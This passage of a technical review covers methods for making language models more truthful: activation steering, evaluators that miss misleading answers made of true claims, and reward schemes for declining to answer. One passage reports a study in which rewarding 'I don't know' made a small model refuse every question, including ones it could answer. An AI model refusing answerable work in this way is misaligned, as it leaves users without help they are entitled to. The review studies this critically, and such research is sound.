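ITI has no such cutoff, and its push also applies at positions where there is no fact to correct. Suppose that before the last token of the Curie answer, a model gives "1910" a probability of 60 percent, "1911" 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores, and adding b to the score of "1911" multiplies its odds by $e^b$. Suppose "1911" has a 0.01 percent chance at each of the other 25 positions and the boost applies there too.

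| Boost b | "1911" as the last token (%) | A stray "1911" among the other 25 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 54 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 76 | 2 |
| 4 | 96 | 13 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

A boost of 2 usually corrects the date and rarely does harm. A boost of 8 makes the right date almost certain, but the model will probably have already written something like "She shared the 1911 Nobel". Each stray token also becomes part of the model's input, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

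A steering direction changes the scores of thousands of tokens at once, without anyone choosing them individually. If true answers in the training examples often contain "no" or "not", strong steering toward truth may instead steer the model toward denial. A KL penalty can discourage such drift in reinforcement learning, but steering has no built-in equivalent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing the strength as ad hoc tuning.

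### What the trade-off looks like in measurements

Most studies measure fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability a measuring model gives each token. A perplexity of 16 means the measuring model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Steering doesn't have to raise perplexity much. In *VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward chosen human values, perplexity rose only from 13.98 to 16.05.

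Stronger steering makes a model's text less fluent. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random subset of tokens to reduce toxicity or express an emotion. Past a certain strength, the intended effect leveled off while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse. Restoring the activations' original size and penalizing repetition cut perplexity from about 82 to 30. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model toward seven styles of question. Stronger steering made the questions match the target style better, but eventually made their fluency and format worse.

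Perplexity can miss repetition, the most common failure, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) steered four models toward 60 topics with ITI and two other methods. One continuation kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Across the experiments, perplexity did not correlate with a judge model's fluency ratings. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings.

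In models without instruction training, steering that brought up the topic made the text less fluent and less responsive to the prompt. The instruction-tuned versions stayed fluent, but steering mostly had little effect on them. This is hard to reconcile with ITI's large effect on Llama-2-7B-chat. Perhaps a chat model already tends to answer trick questions cautiously, so weak steering is enough, whereas it has no such tendency to mention carrots when asked to describe a place. None of these fluency studies measured truth, so they show how steering damages text but not which strength would be best for factual answers.

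### Choosing when and how strongly to push

Cheng and colleagues' own method, FASB, steers the model only when its answer seems untruthful. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability p that the answer has become untruthful. If p exceeds a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and steers the model with strength p × α as it rewrites them and finishes the answer.

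If the probes reacted at "1910", FASB would cut the Curie answer back to "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in". The model could then end the next sentence before giving a year for the chemistry prize, so FASB can change the earlier choice that led to the error. But the model would also have to write "1903" again while being steered, which could change that year.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA. The second version of FASB steers along the difference between the average activations of true and false answers, instead of training a probe.

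| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| FASB, trained probes | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| FASB, averages | 88.4 | 95.0 | 83.9 |

Backtracking was essential. Without it, the version with trained probes scored 62.1, worse than no steering, and using the question alone to decide whether to steer scored 72.6. Adjusting the strength was less clearly useful. Steering at a fixed strength, only on answers that crossed the threshold, scored 82.1 on written answers, slightly above the full method, but did worse on multiple-choice questions. So most of the gain on written answers seems to come from choosing when to steer.

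Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the best steering strength differs from question to question. Their method, LITO, writes an answer at each of five strengths, and a small network picks one or declines to answer. They score methods by the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, counting a refusal as truthful. For Llama-2-7B-chat on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the score rose from 29.2 without steering to 31.7 with the best single strength and 38.8 with LITO. On TruthfulQA, the best single strength scored 49.9 and LITO scored 49.6. For some questions, no strength helped. For example, the model did not correctly name a red flag with a gold star at any of the five strengths.

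Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) compared a constant push on every token with two methods that leave most tokens alone. Both methods measure how far each token's activations lie along an honesty direction and change only those below a threshold. One moves them to a target value, and the other reflects them across the threshold, so tokens just below it barely move. On Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods restored much of the honesty that a malicious instruction had suppressed, but the constant push caused more repetition in long conversations and damaged the model's general abilities the most. When the researchers steered toward compassion instead, a strong constant push beyond the 30th of the model's 80 layers made its answers far less coherent.

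Honesty in that study means admitting to a known failure, such as having missed a security flaw in a code review. Steering a model to admit something stated in its instructions is a different task from steering it to recall a fact, such as when Curie won a prize.

Other methods use more elaborate ways to decide how to steer at each token. *Control Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate policy to select which internal feature to amplify at each token, and can locate the tokens where that choice determines whether the answer is right. *TRACESTEER* (2026) works on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several rounds, and adjusts the steering according to the model's uncertainty.

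Hiding false text token by token doesn't always work much better than hiding it sentence by sentence. In *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024) gave models a mixture of true and false information and hid the parts that a probe judged false, using either method. With one piece of information per question, Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 49.1 percent to 62.5 percent with token-level hiding and 60.6 percent with sentence-level hiding. A Mistral model did slightly better with sentence-level hiding (78.1 versus 77.1 percent). The pieces of information were short candidate answers, so a false sentence probably contained little worth keeping. The difference could be larger in a biography, where one sentence can contain both true and false claims.

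### When the direction detects errors but doesn't correct them

The least encouraging result comes from *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. It pushed each model along the direction that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The push corrected no wrong answers at any of the six strengths tried.

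Roy and colleagues steered at only one layer and one position, just before the answer began, whereas ITI acts on many heads and at every token. It is also a little odd that steering corrected no answers, since even random disturbances might fix an occasional one among hundreds. The steering may have been too weak to change the answers or strong enough to break them, and they acknowledge that their settings may have been wrong for these models. Their result is good evidence that a direction that detects errors won't necessarily correct them, but weaker evidence against steering in general.

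Models do use some components when they choose true answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, silenced 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on two-choice TruthfulQA questions fell from 62.2 to 43.3 percent. Silencing the same number of random neurons had no effect. But amplifying a component that a model needs for right answers may not produce more of them.

### Is the gain in truth or in style?

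Many of these results depend on TruthfulQA, and style alone can reveal many of its correct answers. The current two-choice version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Without access to the questions, it told true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

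Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is often appropriate on TruthfulQA, since the right response to a myth is to deny it. But ITI and FASB learn their steering directions from TruthfulQA's answers and are then tested on questions from the same collection, so a direction that represents "deny the premise" would score well, and so would a model that had merely become more negative. Such a direction wouldn't help with the Curie answer, where the model has to replace one year with another.

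Some evidence suggests that the directions capture more than style. Cheng and colleagues tested directions learned from TruthfulQA on multiple-choice versions of two ordinary trivia collections, where most answers are short and negation should help little. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 49.5 to 56.5 with ITI and 59.3 with FASB. On TriviaQA, it rose from 61.2 to 66.5 with ITI and 67.6 with FASB. These gains are mostly modest, and they come from ranking supplied answers rather than writing them. The false options, which GPT-4 wrote in the versions that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used, may also have surface cues of their own.

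Switching to another benchmark may make the problem worse. In HaluEval QA, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. Namjoo and colleagues therefore removed the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA. On the 476 pairs that remain, the features do barely better than chance (AUC 0.528). A steering method that kept its gains on those pairs would be more convincing, although the cleaning removes only the cues that these six features can detect.

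### From one sentence to a biography

The gains in truth described above come from short answers or from choosing among given ones. DoLa's closest test to long writing gives a model a long passage and four continuations, only one of them factually correct. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points, much less than the 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, though the two tests measure different things. Comparing the final layer with late layers worked best for short answers, and comparing it with early layers worked best for long passages, which contain many tokens that state no fact. A biography mixes tokens that state facts with tokens that don't, so one choice of layers may not suit all of it.

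Small risks also add up over a long answer. If steering has a 0.1 percent chance of disrupting the text at each token, it will spoil about 3 percent of 26-token answers but 33 percent of 400-token answers. Intervening only when a probe flags a possible error reduces this risk, but it depends on the probe's accuracy. If one entity in ten is false, even the better of Obeso and colleagues' probes would trigger more needless rewrites than useful ones. A rewrite that went back ten tokens could also change correct details nearby.

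None of these steering studies counted the supported and unsupported claims in long answers, so it's not yet clear whether the gains extend to them. Such a count would have to include correct claims, since steering that makes a model vague would also reduce its false ones. Goodfire's RLFR did pass a test of this kind, but it inserts corrections into the text instead of steering the activations.

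## How can an answer made of true claims mislead?

Counting supported and unsupported claims would still miss one kind of bad answer. Suppose that a user asks whether a new drug for high blood pressure works, and a model replies:

> The drug lowered blood pressure. The trial enrolled 400 people.

Both sentences are true, but the answer leaves out that the researchers stopped the trial early because the drug was harming patients. A reader would probably conclude that the drug is worth taking.

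Most of the methods described so far would find nothing wrong with this answer. An evaluator that checks claims counts both as supported. Binary RAR returns 1, because a report of the trial contradicts neither sentence. FSPO gives both sentences a positive advantage, and BALTO finds no hallucinated token, so it leaves the answer alone. Probes for falsehood have a similar gap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes to detect statements a model believes to be false, and its definition excludes "misleading but true statements".

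An answer made of true claims can mislead by leaving out relevant facts, presenting facts about two people under one name, or telling real events in an order that suggests the wrong cause.

### Two people under one name

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley that Llama-2-13b-chat wrote. It says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, known for American football. A reader would think that one man died in his thirties. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100 percent.

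Strictly speaking, this biography is false, since the swimmer didn't die in 1970. But the evaluator misses the error if it splits the text into separate claims and checks each one against any page about someone named Dick Hanley.

Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore first groups the claims that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. If a biography seems to describe one person but combines three true claims about a swimmer with two about another man, its score falls from 5/5 to 3/5.

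In one study, language models wrote biographies for names that several people on Wikipedia share. For each name, the model received five retrieved passages, which could describe different people. Human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People whose facts appear | People a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
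| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, and D-FActScore reverses the order. Llama copied more closely from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. The passage titles often included a label such as "(Swimmer)", which gave the models some help in telling people apart. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did hardly better than the 13-billion-parameter one. Newer models may mix people up less often, but a metric that checks each claim separately would still miss the mistake when it happens.

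### True events in a misleading order

Suppose that Mike was violent toward Amy, that she then left him, and that she later went out with John. If a summary puts the evening with John first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use a story like this to introduce MontageLie, a test made of such summaries. They built it from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books:

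1. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time. Its instructions said that each new event happened after the earlier ones, and told it not to add unnecessary linking phrases.

The amount of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that end up in the wrong order:

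$$D = \frac{\text{reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where n is the number of events. If the story about Amy runs "evening with John, violence, breakup", two of its three pairs are reversed and D is 0.67. Each true summary has four false versions, from easy (D between 0.80 and 0.90) to extreme (between 0.05 and 0.15). The extreme version is the hardest to detect because it differs least from the truth. Two annotators checked 200 false versions and found that at least 96 percent at each level changed the meaning of the story, while at least 98 percent kept the individual events intact.

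Each evaluator scored the true and false summaries against the original script or book text. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a true summary scores higher than a false one.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Atomic claims | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
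| Llama-3.3-70B | Whole summary | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Claims and their order | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did better when it judged the whole summary, so splitting the text removed information it could have used. But its score of 0.64 was still poor, and the smallest models, with one to three billion parameters, did no better than guessing even with the whole summary. When GPT-4o mini retold the true summaries with flashbacks and similar devices, their scores hardly changed, so the judges weren't simply penalizing stories told out of sequence.

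DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, checks the order explicitly. It separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks both kinds of claim, then puts the correct events in order twice, once following the source and once following the summary. The score is

$$\alpha\, S_E\, (1 - D) + (1 - \alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all claims that are events. If the misleading story about Amy also contains one correct description, α is 3/4 and the score is 0.75 × 1 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, although all four claims are true.

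DoveScore beat FActScore by 15 points but the best whole-summary judge by only one, and at the extreme level it came slightly behind. Its formula gives every pair of events equal weight, which helps explain these results. In a story with ten events, swapping two neighboring ones reverses one pair out of 45, so the order score falls only to 0.98. It falls by the same amount whether the swap changes who started a fight or makes no difference to the story.

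All of these evaluators used models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. A language model wrote MontageLie's stories, so they may not reflect how people mislead each other.

A false connection between true claims can also be explicit. Chiang and Lee imagine someone writing that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both claims are true, and D-FActScore doesn't detect the false link between them. *Beware of deception* (2023) includes a claim from a real television ad that Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. Fact-checkers rated it half-true, partly because it wasn't clear that the education cuts had anything to do with the tax breaks.

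### A decisive fact left out

The rating came from PolitiFact, which checks American political claims for completeness as well as accuracy. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), PolitiFact requires a "True" statement to have nothing significant missing, and it rates a claim "Half True" if the claim is right in part but omits key facts or distorts their context.

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth more narrowly, as an accurate claim that omits evidence which would make its implied message much less plausible. In their example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but the politician leaves out that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed. The politician also leaves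 out that hiring was strongest in hospitality and retail, but this omission is harmless because that fact wouldn't weaken the message.

Models can produce half-truths without anyone intending to deceive. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had groups of models discuss ethical dilemmas and news stories. GPT-5 reduced each case to a list of facts, on average about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story, and marked the critical ones. Each model started with some of the facts and an opinion, and the group discussed the case for three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 compared the full list with the facts that at least one model still mentioned, and judged whether those remaining facts would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding of the case.

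| After round | Ethical dilemmas, misleading (%) | News stories, misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 58.4 |

The surviving facts all came from the original list, so a claim-level evaluator using that list would have accepted them all. Cases that kept fewer facts were more often misleading, but the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.31). Wan and colleagues conclude that it also matters which facts disappear, and that losing caveats, conditions and counterevidence is especially harmful, but they leave it to later work to test which kinds of omission mislead. Their conclusion is plausible, since the surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. A good first test would be to compare these results with those from lists that had the same number of facts deleted at random.

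### Would a judge of the whole answer notice?

These are faults of the whole answer. A response-level judge reads the whole answer, but it catches these faults only if it checks for them.

A search for contradictions could catch the merged biography if the judge treats it as the life of one man, because the swimmer's page would then conflict with the date of death. The reordered story is harder to catch because the judge needs a source that establishes the order of events and has to compare that order with the answer's. MontageLie's judges had the source but were instructed to check consistency in general. The answer about the drug contains no contradiction, so the judge needs information that the trial ended early and has to recognize that this would change the reader's conclusion.

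Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested this ability on news previews, each with a headline and an image. They call a preview misleading if its omissions give readers a substantially different impression than the full article would. The models received both the preview and the article, so they had the information the preview left out.

| Model | Misleading previews caught (%) | Fair previews wrongly flagged (%) |
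|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71 | 32 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, with reasoning | 79 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on verdicts alone | 75 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to compare impressions (OMGuard) | 88 | 16 |

The small model missed more than half of the misleading previews. With reasoning, it caught more but also began to flag harmless differences. The largest model did much better but still missed about a quarter. OMGuard writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article, then compares the two. It caught more misleading previews than the version trained on verdicts alone but also raised more false alarms, so its accuracy was only two points higher.

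The test probably makes the task look easier than it is. Li, Wu and colleagues kept only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict, which removes most borderline cases.

Spelling out the implied message helped in Tang, Wang and Tung's experiments too. Their method, TRACER, adds three steps to an ordinary fact-checker:

1. Separate the evidence the claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out.
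2. Infer the conclusion the claim invites.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, ask whether it would survive if each were false, and look for omitted evidence that bears on the ones that matter.

The answer about the drug implies that patients should take it. That conclusion depends on the drug being safe, and the reason for stopping the trial shows that it isn't.

With TRACER, one fact-checking system found 66.8 percent of the half-truths in a set of 2,000 political claims, up from 37.9 percent. Its F1 score for half-truths, which combines this share with the precision of its "half-true" verdicts, rose from 44.4 to 60.5. Inferring the conclusion, without the list of assumptions, accounted for 6.5 points of that gain.

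However, the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so journalists had already collected the missing context. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, tested a system that has to search for that context among about 42,000 documents. One copy of a model argues for the claim, a second looks for missing context, and a third gives the verdict. The system's F1 for half-truths was 61.1 when it was given all the relevant evidence and 56.5 when it had to search. A single model using the same evidence scored 51.1 and 41.5, respectively. On AVeriTeC, another collection of claims, the debating system scored only 23.8 on the category for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

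Without outside evidence, a judge can't reliably tell whether a message misleads. *RCMN* (2026) found that models given only a message and brief context could often infer how readers would interpret it and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on missing information.

True statements can also mislead the judge. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models true information that didn't apply to the question. On questions the models had answered correctly without this information, they switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29 percent of the time on average. One model did so 73 percent of the time, and the other five between 16 and 26 percent.

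If a developer had a judge that reliably detected omissions, response-level training could use its verdicts without locating an error. Suppose one of four sampled answers mentions why the trial ended and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. GRPO would make the extra sentence more likely, whereas BALTO would still leave all four answers alone.

### What a reward for completeness can do

A cheaper approach is to reward recall, as KLCF does, by comparing the answer with a list of facts it should contain. The usual formula, which *LongRecall* (2025) also uses, counts every fact on the list equally. *Beyond Precision* instead gives each fact a weight:

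$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the facts covered}}{\text{total weight of all facts}}.$$

A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5, separately for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The fact's weight combines the two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the list for the drug question has five facts: the drug lowered blood pressure (weight 1), the researchers stopped the trial because of harm (1), the trial enrolled 400 people (0.5), the dose was one pill a day (0.25), and 12 hospitals took part (0.25).

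| Answer | Precision | Equal recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| With the dose and the hospitals added | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| With the harm added | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Only the harm | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the best-scoring answer still hides the harm. Weighting the facts by importance corrects this, but only if the rating model gives the harm enough weight. If it gave that fact a weight of 0.5, the second and third answers would tie at 0.80. If the list came from a press release that didn't mention the harm, the reward couldn't favor the third answer.

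People don't always agree on which facts are important. In the study of deliberation, annotators shown pairs of facts agreed only moderately with each other about which was critical, and they agreed with GPT-5 77 percent of the time.

Better weights wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the importance of an omission depends on what the answer says. The last answer in the table omits four of the five facts and scores lowest, yet it misleads less than the first. Leaving out the harm is worse after "The drug lowered blood pressure" than after "The trial enrolled 400 people", but the harm has the same weight in both cases. TRACER takes the rest of the claim into account by checking whether the missing evidence undermines the implied conclusion. But in the political test, PolitiFact gave a different rating to about 45 percent of the claims TRACER labeled half-true, so a reward based on TRACER's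 verdicts would often penalize answers that weren't half-truths.

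## What happens to hedges and admissions of ignorance?

Leaving out a decisive fact can mislead readers, but sometimes a model omits a fact because it hasn't learned it. If a model hasn't reliably learned when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, it can decline to answer or write "probably in 1910". Neither response is easy to label as true or false. Whether a model gives either one depends largely on what its developers reward.

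### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model, asked only for the year of the chemistry prize, would get it right 30 percent of the time. It would average 0.3 points by guessing and get none for saying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its instructions may lead a judge to rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

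Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and declined the rest. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, which made more than three times as many errors. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else creates the same incentive to guess during training.

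### The confidence threshold

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error costs L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct expects to earn

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the developer therefore sets the penalty to

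$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75 percent a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90 percent a penalty of 9. (In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75 percent as 2, which seems to be a mistake.) The developer can get the same effect by giving 0 points for errors and t points for declining, where t is the threshold. Binary RAR gives the full point for declining, so on a short question a guess never scores higher than "I don't know".

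### TruthRL: three rewards instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be correct.

Suppose the model answers the question about the chemistry prize four times, with "1911", "I don't know", "1910" and "1910". If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, "I don't know" and "1910" both get an advantage of −0.58. With TruthRL's rewards, "1911" gets +1.51, "I don't know" gets +0.30 and each "1910" gets −0.90. With two right answers and one wrong, "I don't know" would get −0.30. Training therefore encourages the model to decline questions it gets wrong more often than right, without anyone having to label those questions in advance.

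The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model was given retrieved documents with each question. R-Tuning, an older method, finds questions the model never answers correctly in 256 attempts and trains it to answer them with "I don't know".

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
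| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Two rewards (+1, −1) | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the model trained with the two-valued reward, but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL declined 84.5 percent, while the model trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong. TruthRL's tendency to decline also generalized reasonably to other tasks. On the GSM8K math problems, it declined 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent, whereas R-Tuning declined 91.3 percent.

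Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining. When right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, a reward of a for declining makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2, which is 25 percent for −0.5 and 75 percent for +0.5. The share of wrong answers was 26.9 percent with −0.5, 19.4 percent with 0 and 15.8 percent with +0.5. They conclude that 0 works best, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. If declining counted as half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, about 52 to 49. The right reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

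### When the reward for declining goes too far

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers after training.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer (%) | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
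|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold rule explains most of this pattern. Before training, Granite answered 47 percent of the questions correctly. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything when the threshold is below 47 percent and nothing when it is above. Granite came close to this, with the jump falling between thresholds of 38 and 50 percent. It had some ability to distinguish them, since at the 50 percent threshold it got about 71 percent of the questions it still answered right. That accuracy suggests that some answers were worth giving at the 65 percent threshold too, but there it stopped answering altogether. GRPO may have made this hard to reverse, since it provides no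 training signal on a question once the model declines in all eight samples.

Qwen3 had more knowledge and was more selective about which questions it declined, so the same reward can make one model appropriately cautious and another useless. These figures come from a test set of only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the two models is too large to be chance.

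The opposite problem appeared on open-ended math problems. Before training, Granite almost never said "I don't know" there (0.03 percent of the time), so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an example to reinforce. After reinforcement learning, it solved 66 percent of the problems, got 34 percent wrong and declined none. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model first on examples with a random 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The model learned to decline 39 percent of the time, but it solved only 35 percent of the problems and still got 26 percent wrong, so it lost far more correct answers than it avoided wrong ones.

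### Telling the model the rule

A developer could instead state the scoring rule in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four of the strongest models of late 2025. They also tested a simple selection method in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows the average score when each error subtracts one point.

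| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and comparing two answers helped three of them at least as much. The models also declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy, and they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the comparison, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

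A stated rule can also encourage guessing when it is appropriate. Under a prompt stating that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit from selection. When they sampled more answers from the untrained Llama model and took a majority vote, it made fewer errors, answered more questions correctly and declined more often. Training for accuracy alone removed most of this benefit because the model no longer declined. Selection needs no training, but it requires extra samples for every question, while training is done only once. Training on three rewards therefore needs to be compared with selection, which is simple and fairly effective.

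### From one question to a whole biography

All of these results come from questions with a single answer, where a model either answers or declines entirely. The threshold rule works badly on a long answer if the whole answer gets a single verdict. A biography with 30 claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, has only a 21 percent chance of being free of errors. Under TruthRL's rewards, a model should refuse to write it, even though each claim would pass a threshold of 75 or 90 percent by itself. Applying the rule to each claim would be more sensible, because the model would leave out only the claims it doubts.

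A model can also be careful without declining to answer, and Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out details, asking questions and hedging. They suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which it has enough confidence. Suppose a model is 30 percent sure that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 but 90 percent sure that she won it between 1905 and 1915. If the threshold is 75 percent, it should give the range. A claim-level checker can handle this because the range is a different claim from the exact year and is true.

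A hedge is harder to handle. "Probably in 1910" gives the same precise date as "in 1910", but with less confidence. If the year is wrong, the hedged sentence isn't false in the same way, since a person can reasonably think something probable that turns out to be wrong. But a reader will still come away believing in the wrong year.

### What a checker does with "probably"

Suppose the Curie answer ends "She probably won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910". The evaluator's instructions for splitting an answer into claims determine how the hedge affects the score. The table shows the share of supported claims with the wrong date and with the right one.

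| Treatment of the hedge | "Probably" with 1910 | "Probably" with 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "probably" and check the date | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Skip the hedged claim as unverifiable | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Keep "probably" and accept the claim either way | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

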